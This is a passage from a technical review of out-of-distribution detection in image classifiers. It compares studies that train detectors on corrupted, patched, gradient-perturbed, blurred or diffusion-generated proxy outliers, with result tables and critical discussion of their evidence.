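Results for the reverse pair are only slightly better. With CIFAR-10 as familiar and CIFAR-100 as novel, graded labels raised TNR from 42.9% to 48.3% but lowered AUROC from 86.5% to 85.6%. Real outliers raised the two figures to 78.5% and 95.7%. This comparison may unfairly favor real outliers, though, because such a broad web collection probably includes pictures of many CIFAR-100 classes, even with the CIFAR images themselves removed.

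The results for a classifier of food dishes were less stable. On average, graded labels raised its TNR from 11.8% to 85.4%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, however, its TNR was only 64.9%, with a standard deviation of 11 points over five training runs, whereas training on real outliers gave almost 100%. This result is surprisingly poor, because telling a plate of food from a truck should be easier than telling a hamster from a cat.

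### One corruption at a time

Techapanurak and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with fewer kinds of corruption. The classifier detected 25.2% of the novel images after ordinary training and 86.0% after training with all 15 kinds. The table shows the results of training with each kind alone, at all five severities.

| Only corruption in training | TNR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|
| Elastic transformation | 77.9% |
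| JPEG compression | 63.0% |
| Shot noise | 39.2% |
| Motion blur | 37.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 37.2% |
| Frosted glass blur | 37.2% |
| Defocus blur | 34.9% |
| Frost | 34.9% |
| Zoom blur | 32.8% |
| Pixelation | 31.2% |
| Fog | 30.4% |
| Brightness | 30.2% |
| Snow | 26.9% |
| Contrast | 26.8% |
| Impulse noise | 25.9% |

Thirteen of the 15 kinds of corruption helped only a little when used alone, and the other two helped far more. Blur and noise, the obvious choices, raised TNR by at most 14 points. Training on elastic transformation alone gave most of the benefit of training on the full set.

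An elastic transformation stretches and squeezes small regions of the image, so a cat gets wavy outlines but keeps roughly its own colours and fur. Techapanurak and colleagues do not explain why this works so well. Perhaps a network trained to detect warped outlines must learn something about the shapes of familiar objects, which then helps with new objects. Or the network may only be detecting the faint traces left by interpolating between pixels to warp the image, which are much like those of resizing. JPEG compression, which came second, also leaves characteristic traces.

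Combining several kinds of corruption usually helped. The three kinds of noise together reached 59.7%, although none of them passed 40% alone. Fog, brightness and contrast together reached 65.0%, more than double the best of the three alone. But elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression together reached only 58.4%, lower than either elastic transformation or JPEG compression alone. The results have no error bars, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

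Adding kinds of corruption also changes the labels. A single kind has five severities and therefore at most five different targets. If the corruption is mild, as a change in brightness usually is, all five targets will be close to the ordinary label, and the network will never learn to give a nearly uniform output. A larger set of corruptions adds both new types of damage and new targets on the scale from familiar to unknown, so the ablation can't separate their effects.

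### Pasting patches before corrupting

In 2022, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues used the same family of corruptions with a reject class, but first pasted into each image a rectangle from an image of another class. The rectangle's sides are √(1 − r) times those of the image, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. With r = 0.75, for example, a 16 × 16 patch from a dog image covers a quarter of a 32 × 32 cat image. They then applied a random corruption at a random severity. Adding one stand-in outlier for every in-distribution image roughly doubles the training time, from five and a half minutes to over ten per pass on Tiny ImageNet.

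Each kind of proxy was tested by training the same network on CIFAR-10 with a reject class and changing only the images in that class. The table gives averages over the house numbers and the cropped and resized scenes and objects. The first row shows a classifier trained without proxies and scored by its largest class probability.

| Proxies in the reject class | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
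| None (ordinary classifier) | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| Blends of two whole images | 60.6% | 90.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Pasted patches (CutMix) | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Mixed corruptions | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| Pasted patches, then mixed corruptions | 98.4% | 99.5% |

On CIFAR-10, moving from Gaussian noise to mixed corruptions raises TNR by 26 points. Adding the patches raises it by another 0.4 points, which is less than the 0.8-point standard deviation over three runs of the full method. The corruptions alone therefore account for nearly all of the result, at least on this dataset.

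The patches helped more on CIFAR-100, where adding them to the corruptions raised average TNR from 96.0% to 99.3%. With patches alone, average TNR was 76%, and the classifier caught only 10.4% of house-number images, compared with 20.9% for the ordinary classifier and 98.5% for the one trained on corruptions alone.

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also varied the size of the patch. TNR on CIFAR-10 was 99.8% when r could take any value from 0 to 1, but dropped to 84.1% when r was kept between 0.1 and 0.9. The excluded values are those where nearly the whole picture comes from one photograph, so the proxy is almost an ordinary corrupted image. The drop may be because every remaining proxy has a visible seam around its patch, which lets the network recognise proxies without learning as much about the corruption. Consistent with this, 84.1% is close to the 83.2% for pasted patches without any corruption,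 though the two figures come from different selections of test sets.

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues attribute the success of their proxies to diversity, which they measure by passing the proxies through an ordinary classifier and averaging the distance from each proxy's raw outputs to those of its nearest neighbour. As evidence, they compared Gaussian noise with speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels. Speckle noise had higher diversity (2.16 against 1.71) and a higher average TNR (94% against 77%).

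Two kinds of noise are too few to establish a rule, and another experiment in the same paper goes against it. Blending two whole images and then corrupting the result gave a diversity of 3.3, almost as high as the full method's 3.4, but caught only 68% of the novel images in a test where the full method caught 98%. Pasting patches without corruption gave a diversity of only 2.3 but caught 94%.

The speckle result still matters because it shows that a single kind of noise can do nearly as well as the whole set. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because Gaussian noise averages 77.4% in this comparison and 71.5% in the earlier one, even though both use CIFAR-10 and the same network design. Differences of a few points between such experiments therefore mean little.

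None of the main tests in this study pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. The nearest substitute is ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 unmodified photographs chosen because classifiers confidently mistake them for familiar objects. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the full method detected 44.2% of them, and Generalized ODIN, a 2020 method that trains on no outliers, detected 43.8%. On the usual test sets, the two methods detected 97.1% and 86.5%, so the full method's lead was 10.6 points there but only 0.4 points on ImageNet-O.

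Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 detector, for which cats are a familiar class, on three photographs from the internet. It gave reject probabilities of 0.88 for a cougar, 1.00 for a tiger and 0.98 for a lioness. Such a detector should reject these animals, but three pictures are very few. Internet pictures are also processed differently from CIFAR-10 images, so the test would need pictures of ordinary cats from the same source as a control.

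### Why noise failed and mixed corruptions worked

The negative report from Hendrycks and colleagues and the two positive ones differ in at least the corruptions, their severity, the labels, the training schedule and the test sets. Controlled comparisons exist for only some of these differences.

The best-supported finding is that the choice of corruption affects detection. Both later studies replaced Gaussian noise with the full set of corruptions while keeping the network, the type of label and the test sets the same. TNR rose from 37% to 86% in one and from 72% to 98% in the other. Elastic transformation and speckle noise each did well alone, so a wide selection may work mainly because it is likely to include a corruption that suits the test sets.

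Training on Gaussian noise raised TNR in both later studies, by 12 and 15 points. In the reject-class study, however, AUROC was 93.2% with noise and 93.5% without, so the noise-trained detector was better at the one threshold where TNR is measured but no better over the whole ranking. Hendrycks and colleagues, who originally found no improvement, do not say which measure they used, so the three results may be more consistent than they seem.

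None of these studies tested how corruption severity affects the result. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report how strong their noise was, and the later studies mixed all five severities in every run. The original failure could have come from faint noise, which would have taught the classifier to be uncertain about images that still clearly showed a cat, or from strong noise, which would have made the proxies trivial to recognise.

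Labels are unlikely to be the explanation, because uniform targets worked in the preliminary experiment of Techapanurak and colleagues once the images had many kinds of corruption. Switching to graded labels clearly improved only classification accuracy. The share of corrupted images also fell from a half to a fifth in that comparison, but results with graded labels barely depended on the share as long as it stayed below about a half.

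The evidence on the reject class is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it worked less well than uniform predictions, even with real outliers, while Hebbalaguppe and colleagues argue that it separates novel images more cleanly. Bitterwolf and colleagues found little difference between the losses when the rest of the training was the same.

The training schedule may have affected the results. Hendrycks and colleagues usually added outliers only in the last 10 epochs. When they included real outliers from the start, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 improved from 9.5% to 6.2%. Techapanurak and colleagues also got better results by training from scratch. None of these studies repeated the noise experiment under both schedules.

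The test sets probably matter as much as the corruptions do. A single detector with graded labels caught 98% of one set of novel images and 14% of another, a wider gap than any change of corruption produced. Both positive studies rely heavily on the cropped and resized scenes and objects, where corrupted images work best. The eight test sets of Hendrycks and colleagues included textures, synthetic noise and CIFAR-100, so their average covers a different mix of images. None of the three papers runs both a noise-trained detector and one trained on mixed corruptions on both collections, which would check this directly.

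### Results since 2024

*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) compared Gaussian noise with several other ways of making outliers from in-distribution images. Noise did about as well as the alternatives on CIFAR-10 (97.1% AUROC) but clearly worse than them on CIFAR-100 (84.9%). Shuffling selected pixels worked best on CIFAR-100, while on the easier CIFAR-10 even random shuffling did well. A proxy that works on ten very distinct classes may therefore fail on a hundred more similar ones, which is a reason to distrust results from CIFAR-10 alone.

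Recent benchmarks report results on near and far novelty separately, so high scores on an easy test set no longer hide low scores on a hard one. In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used OpenOOD v1.5, a standard benchmark of this kind. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet without the overlapping classes, and the far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

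| Method (CIFAR-10 is familiar) | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 87.7% | 91.0% |
| Outlier exposure with real images | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| BootOOD | 92.4% | 96.3% |

BootOOD makes its proxies inside the network by blending the features of two familiar images from different classes. It then trains the network to give the blends shorter feature vectors than real images. Without any outside data, it performs almost as well as training on real outliers for near novelty and slightly better for far novelty. The comparison includes no detector trained on corrupted images, so the 2021 and 2022 scores can't be placed in this table.

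Wang and colleagues also tried proxies made by shuffling, but left them out of their main results because they helped more with far novelty than with near novelty. They give no figures for this, but graded labels followed the same pattern, doing very well on house numbers and scenes and poorly on CIFAR-10.

Training on real outliers has a drawback too. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with selected Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers. It became better at detecting most kinds of semantic shift but worse at classifying familiar objects under covariate shift, because it had learned to make low-confidence predictions on many kinds of input.

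Other researchers now try to make artificial outliers that show something new. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes Dream-OOD, which picks unfamiliar points in a space of image representations and turns them into realistic photographs with an image generator called a diffusion model. Such a generator could in principle produce a sharp picture of a fox. Training on Dream-OOD's images improved detection on ImageNet across a wide range of test sets.

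## Experiments on whether the proxy must destroy the content

Graded labels let Techapanurak and colleagues train on mild and severe corruptions together. Other researchers propose using only corruptions that destroy the object.

### The case for destroying the object

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation*, count only semantic shift as OOD. A corrupted picture of a cat is therefore still ID if the cat is recognisable, because its class hasn't changed. Using that picture for outlier exposure trains the classifier to give "cat" a high probability on clean pictures of cats but to give all classes equal probabilities on the corrupted one. Ma and colleagues expect this to lower classification accuracy and to harm detection too, because better classifiers tend to be better detectors.

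The severity of the conflict depends on whether the network can distinguish an original from its corrupted copy. If the corruption is so faint that the two are effectively identical, and both losses have equal weight, the best a cat-and-dog classifier can do on even the clearest cat is 75/25, halfway between certainty and a 50/50 split. If the network can distinguish them, it can satisfy both demands just by learning to detect the corruption.

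Whether a corruption preserves meaning also depends on the task. Mirroring a picture of a cat still leaves a cat, whereas a mirrored 4 is not a proper digit. For digit datasets, Ma and colleagues therefore added flipped digits to the proxies, except those that look the same after a flip, such as 0 and 8.

Their main experiments use dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images from which a network can still learn the task. They compressed CIFAR-10 to ten images per class, added an equal number of compressed outliers, and trained a small network with three convolutional layers. The table shows the network's average AUROC on textures, scenes and objects.

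| Outliers in training | What the corruption does | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.1% |
| Heavy blur | makes the image unrecognisable | 64.7% |
| Colour inversion | inverts some of the colour channels | 66.5% |
| Patch shuffling | cuts the image into 6 to 8 patches and rearranges them | 69.3% |
| Speckle noise | brightens each pixel by a random factor between 1 and 2 | 70.7% |
| All four corruptions | – | 72.5% |
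| Real photographs | – | 71.3% |

The four corruptions together did slightly better than real photographs, but their ranking does not support the argument for using them. Heavy blur, the only corruption designed to leave nothing recognisable, gained less than a point. Speckle noise gained the most, though a cat's outline should usually survive it. Patch shuffling, which keeps ears and fur intact but breaks up their arrangement, came second. In a separate comparison, images of pure noise, which have no content, raised AUROC by 3.5 points, about half as much as real photographs.

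The predicted loss of accuracy did not appear either. The network classified 51.9% of images correctly when trained with all four corruptions as outliers and 51.7% when trained without outliers. Ma and colleagues don't give accuracy for each corruption separately, which would have been a more direct test.

When the comparison was repeated with the full training sets, AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 66.7% without outliers, 77.8% with real photographs and 82.1% with the corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, real photographs did slightly better than corrupted images, at 93.2% against 92.3%. Neither test pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, where graded labels had done badly. In the distilled CIFAR-100 experiment, the corrupted images beat real photographs by 6 to 9 points on four collections, including the resized scenes and objects, but did slightly worse on Places365, another collection of scenes.

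### Severe corruption in medical images

*Know Your Space* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2023) compared outliers made by heavily corrupting images with outliers that never exist as images. It used ten medical datasets: one of skin lesions, one of colorectal tissue, and eight of small images, including blood cells, retinal scans and abdominal CT.

Their outlier score is the energy,

E(x) = −log Σ exp( z_c(x) ),

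where z_c is the classifier's raw output for class c before softmax. Energy is low when at least one class has a high raw output. During training, a penalty pushes the energy of outliers above −7, and another pushes the energy of extra familiar examples, called inliers, below −20.

For each batch of pixel-space outliers, the program randomly picks one of two methods. It either applies a chain of strong edits to an image, cuts the result into 16 patches and shuffles them, or passes the image through a large filter with random weights. For feature-space outliers, it fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features inside the network and draws points from the sparse edges. These points have no corresponding image, so nobody can tell whether they still show the object.

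The averages below cover all ten datasets. For a blood-cell classifier, for example, a "different kind of image" could be a skin photograph, and a "new class" would be a type of blood cell absent from training. The middle rows use an older, slightly different recipe for pixel-space outliers.

| Examples added in training | AUROC, different kind of image | AUROC, new class |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-space outliers | 67.6% | 58.0% |
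| Feature-space outliers, edited images as inliers | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| Pixel-space outliers | 89.8% | 59.9% |
| Pixel-space outliers, edited images as inliers | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Severe pixel-space outliers, feature-space inliers | 98.5% | 86.5% |

Without inliers, pixel-space outliers lead by 22 points on different kinds of image but by only two on new classes, where both detectors perform little better than chance. Corrupted images again help most with inputs that look very different from the training data.

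Narayanaswamy and colleagues conclude that whether the examples are made in pixel space or feature space matters as much as the kind of alteration. Their ablation on skin lesions suggests that the inliers account for more of this effect than the outliers. With edited images as inliers, adding pixel-space outliers raised AUROC from 71.3% to 77.3%. Replacing those inliers with feature-space ones then raised it to 91.8%. Feature-space inliers without any outliers reached only 72.2%, so the method needs both inliers and outliers.

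The same ablation gives 61.5% for feature-space outliers with edited images as inliers, which would mean that feature-space outliers hurt detection. This figure is hard to trust because the main results give 78.0% on different kinds of image and 75.6% on new classes for what appears to be the same combination on the same dataset. Those results are almost the same as with pixel-space outliers (79.5% and 75.3%).

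The study has no condition with mild pixel-space corruption, so it can't show whether destroying the content is what helped. Its best detector also distinguished familiar tissue images from those taken at a new hospital, with an AUROC of 87%. Both sets contained the same classes, so severe corruption did not produce a detector that responds only to content.

### Damaging only what the classifier relies on

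A corruption spread over the whole picture damages the background along with the object. Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, proposed damaging the object alone. The final version of this work, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, appeared in 2026. The method finds the object by using the classifier under training, and it repeats these steps throughout training:

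1. Feed in a training image x of class c and compute the gradient G = ∂z_c/∂x. For every pixel value, G gives the change in the raw output for the true class when that value rises slightly.
2. Keep the largest entries of G by absolute size, typically the top 10%, and set the rest to zero. These entries should lie mostly on the object.
3. Add the result to the image: x′ = x + αG, where α sets the strength. A variant shuffles the selected pixels among themselves instead.
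4. Train the classifier to label x correctly and to give a uniform output on x′.

The last step is outlier exposure, but the penalty on x′ is slightly different and equals log K minus the entropy of the output. Before the final layer, the network rescales the features of each image to mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. With m features, every feature vector then has length 0.5 · √(m − 1). Longer vectors tend to give more confident outputs, so a fixed length limits overconfidence and keeps the two parts of the loss in balance.

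Adding the gradient makes the proxy hard to reject because, for small α, it raises the raw output for the true class by about α times the sum of the squared entries of G. In a proxy made from a duck image, the pixels where the duck was are damaged, but the network's raw output for "duck" is higher than before.

Regmi tested two situations in which ordinary detectors struggle. The first is a misleading correlation in the training data. In the Waterbirds dataset, about 90% of waterbirds appear against water and 90% of landbirds against land, and the OOD images are backgrounds without birds. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell grey hair from other hair. Most people with grey hair in the dataset are men, and the OOD images show bald men. The second situation is finely divided classes, for which Regmi held out 10 of 100 types of aircraft and 46 of 196 types of car.

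| Familiar data | OOD images | Largest class probability | Real outliers | Regmi's proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | empty backgrounds | 77.2% | 92.6% | 97.5% |
| CelebA | bald men | 82.5% | 70.2% | 86.5% |
| Aircraft | held-out aircraft | 80.5% | 82.9% | 89.8% |
| Cars | held-out cars | 87.1% | 85.6% | 91.9% |

These AUROCs are the best in each row. Compared with an ordinary classifier, accuracy on familiar images never fell by more than about a quarter of a point, and it rose by about 1.5 points on aircraft and cars. Part of the lead in AUROC comes from the test-time score, since Regmi's detectors use more elaborate scores than the largest class probability. With the best of these scores, an ordinary classifier reached 91.9% on Waterbirds and 86.8% on aircraft, which is 5.6 and 3 points below Regmi's detectors.

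The perturbation used for the last column also varies across datasets. Regmi added gradients for birds, aircraft and cars, but Gaussian noise for CelebA. The final detectors for the CIFAR datasets used pixel shuffling. In each case, the chosen perturbation scored highest on the test images, so the results are somewhat optimistic if those scores guided the choice.

The most informative ablation changes only the sign of the gradient. Subtracting αG alters the same pixels by the same amount as adding it, but lowers the network's confidence in the true class. On cars, AUROC was 91.9% with addition, 86.3% with subtraction and 85.4% when the selected pixels were shuffled. On aircraft, the figures were 89.8%, 83.6% and 83.9%. The difference of about six points between addition and subtraction must therefore come from how the classifier responds to the altered pixels.

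It is also doubtful that these proxies destroy the car at all. For cars and aircraft, α was 0.1, while for Waterbirds it started at 300 and fell to 30 during training. These values are not directly comparable because gradients differ in size between networks, but a difference of at least 300-fold suggests that the cars may look almost unchanged to a person. If so, the best proxies for finely divided classes are images that Ma and colleagues would still consider ID.

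### Loss of content or sheer strength

Regmi also varied the strength of Gaussian noise, which none of the studies of single and mixed corruptions had done. At strength 0.01, the noise typically changes a pixel by at most about three of the 255 brightness levels, which is too little to notice. At strength 10, it hides the photograph completely. The table gives AUROC. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

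| Noise strength | CIFAR-100 | Waterbirds, empty backgrounds | CelebA, bald men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88.3% | 74.5% | 61.8% |
| 0.05 | – | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| 0.1 | 86.5% | 90.8% | 86.5% |
| 0.5 | – | 91.7% | 83.1% |
| 1 | 84.9% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| 10 | 81.4% | 86.4% | 80.9% |

The results for birds and portraits partly support Ma and colleagues. Invisible noise gives by far the worst detectors, as expected if the training signal is contradictory. But the best noise strength for portraits is 0.1, at which hair colour is still plainly visible. Noise that removes all content does about five points worse on both datasets, probably because such proxies are too easy to reject.

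On CIFAR-100 the faintest noise works best, even though it destroys none of the image content. Regmi trained the CIFAR networks from scratch, while the bird and portrait networks started from ImageNet weights. This may explain the result, because a network trained from scratch could learn to detect very faint noise and so avoid the contradiction. Such a network would also be a detector of faint noise, and the test sets here are easy.

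Pixel shuffling allows a closer comparison because Regmi could shuffle the same share of pixels either in random places or where the gradient was largest. These are the AUROCs for Waterbirds against empty backgrounds.

| Share of pixels shuffled | Random places | Places the classifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| 20% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 30% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
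| 100% | 89.3% | 89.3% |

Targeting the bird for corruption gains one or two points when the share of corrupted pixels is held fixed. Shuffling the whole image, which leaves neither bird nor background, loses seven or eight points. Regmi's explanation is that the proxies need to keep the background so that the classifier learns not to rely on it. This is plausible, but it also means that the test favours the method, because a lake with a scrambled bird is very close to an empty lake, which the detector has to reject.

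Even this comparison does not fully control for the strength of the corruption. Swapping pixels along the edge of a white bird changes their brightness more than swapping pixels within a plain sky, so shuffling the same share of pixels can produce a stronger corruption. The advantage of aiming is also less consistent on CIFAR-100. The aimed version scored 91.4% against 89.1% with 10% of pixels shuffled, but 89.6% against 90.2% with 20%.

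These experiments show that a proxy can be useful without destroying the object. They don't show how much losing the content contributes to a proxy's usefulness when it does occur. Measuring that would require pairs of corruptions that change the pixels by equal amounts, where only one leaves the object recognisable, as judged by people or an independent classifier. None of these studies did this.

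### Changing the class and keeping the style

An image generator can replace the content without degrading the picture. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SONA, which uses Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images by removing noise in many small steps, guided by a text label. SONA adds noise to a compressed version of a training photograph, stops at a random point, and then removes the noise under a new label, which can turn a barn into an airliner in a similar landscape.

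To keep the landscape, SONA needs to know which parts of the image belong to the barn. At each step, the generator estimates the noise once with the label "barn" and once without a label. Call the difference between the two estimates ψ(barn). Where it is large, the region depends on the label and counts as content. Where it is smallest, the region counts as background. SONA then adjusts the noise estimate by a multiple of

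−M · ψ(barn) + B · ψ(barn) + M′ · (1 − B) · ψ(airliner).

The mask M equals 1 on the barn's content and 0 elsewhere, and the mask B equals 1 on the background and 0 elsewhere. M′ is the content mask for the new label. The first term removes the barn, the second preserves its surroundings, and the third draws the airliner and keeps it from spreading into the background.

The classifier learns to give uniform outputs on the generated images. An extra loss term reduces the information that the features of each generated image share with those of its source, so the classifier must focus on what changed. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, average AUROC on two collections of closely related new classes was 88.4%. Using an ordinary classifier's largest class probability as the score gave 83.3%, outlier exposure with real photographs gave 84.8%, and training with outliers made in feature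 space gave 82.5%. Detectors trained on corrupted images have done worst on this kind of novelty, but Yoon and colleagues did not include one in the comparison.

SONA needs far more computation and data than corruption does. Blurring a photograph takes one line of code and no outside data, whereas SONA needs a generator already trained on a huge collection of captioned images. It makes one new image for every training image, which means roughly 250,000 generator runs for 200 ImageNet classes. It also needs the names of things outside the training set. Yoon and colleagues used the other 800 ImageNet classes, none of which appear in the two test collections, though many resemble classes that do. In a specialised field such as pathology, a general-purpose generator may not be able to depict the alternatives accurately.

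Generated proxies may also give the classifier a shortcut. They have all passed through the generator's decoder, which turns the compressed version back into pixels, while the familiar photographs have not. The classifier could in principle learn to recognise traces of the decoder, just as it can learn to recognise grain. Passing the familiar photographs through the same decoder would remove this difference.

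Generated images also do not always beat simpler edits. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* compares gradient-based proxies with Dream-OOD, the older diffusion method, on 100 ImageNet classes with the same outlier score. The gradient-based proxies averaged 94.0% AUROC against 90.4% for Dream-OOD, but nearly all of that lead came from textures. On a harder collection of closely related classes, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 83.9% and 83.3%.

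## Experiments without class labels

The classifiers in the last two sections learned from images with class labels. A detector can also learn without them, by learning only what normal images look like and scoring each new image by how poorly it fits. This suits a factory that has thousands of photographs of intact parts and no classes to sort them into. Some detectors of this kind score smooth images as more normal than the images they trained on, as described in the theory section. Researchers first used blurred copies in this setting to correct that mistake.

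### Models that prefer blurred images

Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Blurring*, trained two kinds of model on CIFAR-10. One was a VQ-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The other method, random network distillation (RND), uses a pair of networks. The target network g has random weights that never change, and the predictor f learns to reproduce g's output on the training images. The outlier score of a new image is the squared error

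‖f(x) − g(x)‖².

The predictor was trained only on familiar images, so its error should be larger on unfamiliar ones. But both models had a lower loss on blurred test images than on the originals, RND throughout training. On house numbers (SVHN), RND had an AUROC of only 21%.

This preference is widespread. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the probability density that several kinds of trained network gave them. Smooth, uncluttered pictures ranked highest and busy, textured ones lowest. The ranking from PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking from smallest to largest JPEG file size. For three other networks, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.76. One network, DINOv2, did not show the pattern on CIFAR-10 but did on larger photographs.

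Simple training images do not cause the preference for simple images. Lu and colleagues trained Glow, another density model, on a single very complex photograph, and it still ranked the test images much as it did after training on the full dataset (a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89). They leave the reason for the preference open, but *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) at least shows how a smooth image can have a high density without being likely. Density is probability per unit of volume, and simple images lie close to a surface with few dimensions, which has almost no volume. A model can therefore give them a very high density and still almost never generate one.

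### Blurring by dropping singular values

Choi and Chung made most of their blurred copies with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns. For one colour channel d of an image,

d = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ.

Each u and v is a column of numbers, and the symbol ᵀ turns v into a row. The product uvᵀ is a grid in which every row is a multiple of vᵀ. The singular values σ, ordered from largest to smallest, give the weight of each grid. To blur the image, the program sets the K smallest singular values to zero and adds up the remaining weighted grids.

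A made-up 3 × 3 pixel image shows the effect. It has a bright vertical stripe and faint variation in the corners, and it splits into exactly two patterns.

| Image | Pattern with σ₁ = 14.7 | Pattern with σ₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 1 | 2, 8, 2 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 2, 8, 2 | 2, 8, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 8, 3 | 2, 8, 2 | −1, 0, 1 |

Dropping the second pattern leaves the middle column of the table. This removes the variation in the corners but keeps the stripe as sharp as before, whereas a Gaussian blur would have smeared it. "Blur" is therefore a loose name. The operation can preserve sharp edges that run along the rows or columns, and it mostly removes weaker detail that doesn't line up with them. A CIFAR-10 image has up to 32 singular values per channel, so K = 28, one of the settings Choi and Chung used, leaves only four patterns.

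### A second random network

To make RND reject blurred images, Choi and Chung added a second random network. The predictor has to match g₀ on the original images and g₁ on the blurred copies x′, so it minimises

Σ ‖f(x) − g₀(x)‖² + Σ ‖f(x′) − g₁(x′)‖².

At test time, the predictor's output is compared only with that of g₀, and the outlier score is ‖f(x) − g₀(x)‖². If the predictor has learned to match g₁ perfectly on blurred images, a blurred image x′ gets the score ‖g₁(x′) − g₀(x′)‖², which should be large because it is the squared distance between the outputs of two unrelated random networks. An image that resembles neither the originals nor the blurred copies can also get a high score, because the predictor has not learned to match g₀ on such images. A plain discriminator between originals and blurred copies lacks this second source of prediction error.

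The table gives TNR at 95% TPR with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The cosine-transform blur represents the image as a sum of waves, as JPEG does, and keeps only the strongest ones.

| Blurred copies in training | SVHN (house numbers) | LSUN (scenes) | Tiny ImageNet (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 47.4% | 80.3% | 73.8% |
| Cosine-transform blur | 89.9% | 79.7% | 74.8% |
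| Singular-value blur | 96.9% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

Gaussian and cosine-transform blur helped almost only with house numbers, the smoothest of the three test sets, as expected if they correct one specific weakness. With singular-value blur, the detector also caught about 20 percentage points more of the scenes and objects, but it is not clear why. Perhaps the detector must learn more about shapes to tell these copies from the originals, since some sharp edges survive the blur.

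The comparison between types of blur is partly a comparison of strengths, because the Gaussian kernel was at most five pixels wide, which is probably much milder than reducing an image to four patterns. When Tiny ImageNet was the familiar data and training used two strengths of blur, Gaussian blur raised TNR on house numbers from 0.1% to 98.2%, so its 47% on CIFAR-10 is not a general limit. Blur can be too weak. When Choi and Chung dropped only a few small singular values, the detector failed to separate the blurred copies from the originals.

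The Tiny ImageNet detector flagged 0.1% of CIFAR-10 images as outliers when trained without blurred copies, 26.4% when trained with Gaussian blur, and 92.6% when trained with singular-value blur. The two datasets share several classes, so the detector must have flagged many of these images because of how they look, regardless of what they show.

The effect of other alterations depended on the data. For a detector of celebrity portraits tested on CIFAR-10, rotated copies gave a TNR of 93.7%, singular-value blur gave 89.7%, and using both gave 99.3%. Copies with reduced contrast raised the CIFAR-10 detector's TNR on house numbers from 0.8% to 46.8% but lowered it on scenes from 76.2% to zero.

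Choi and Chung also tested whether training on blurred copies taught the network anything about image content. They froze the first 15 layers of each predictor and trained a linear classifier on their output to recognize the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It reached 55.6% accuracy with the blur-trained predictor, 42.1% with ordinary RND and 36.6% with random weights, so training on blurred copies made class information easier to extract. This is modest evidence that the network learned about content, because with a larger classifier on top, the blur-trained layers (86.3%) did no better than random ones (86.6%).

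### Choosing the strength of the blur

These results depend on information that a real user would not have. Choi and Chung chose K using the first 1,000 images of the OOD test data. For CIFAR-10, they tried eight values between 18 and 28 and kept the one that performed best.

They also tested a variant that needs no OOD images and relies instead on effective rank, a measure of how many patterns contribute substantially to an image. To calculate it, they divide each singular value by the sum of all the singular values, compute the entropy of these shares in bits, and raise 2 to that power. In the 3 × 3 example, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12, the entropy is 0.53 bits, and the effective rank is 1.44. Blurring leaves a single pattern, so the entropy falls to 0 and the effective rank to 1.

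The variant makes several sets of blurred copies, each with its own random network. It spaces the sets' average entropies evenly between 50% and 100% of the training images' average. With four sets, the targets are 50%, 62.5%, 75% and 87.5% of that average.

| Blur strength (CIFAR-10 is familiar) | SVHN | LSUN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, tuned on OOD images | 96.9% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
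| Three, evenly spaced | 94.4% | 82.7% | 83.6% |
| Four, evenly spaced | 94.1% | 95.4% | 95.9% |

Four evenly spaced corruption strengths did nearly as well as the tuned one, so tuning explains little of the result on CIFAR-10. The gap was somewhat larger with Tiny ImageNet as the familiar data, where TNR on CIFAR-10 was 88.0% without tuning and 92.6% with it. The user still has to choose the number of sets, and going from three to four changed TNR on scenes by 13 points.

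### Why blur helps where noise may not

An appendix by Choi and Chung examines inputs that differ from familiar images in a direction other than blur. They took a random vector z and removed the part of it that points along the image x:

z⊥ = z − (zᵀx / xᵀx) · x.

They scaled the result to a set percentage of the image's length, added it to the image, and measured the average error of an ordinary RND detector. They repeated this 20 times for the noisy images and reported the run with the lowest error.

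| Input | Average error (× 10⁻⁵) |
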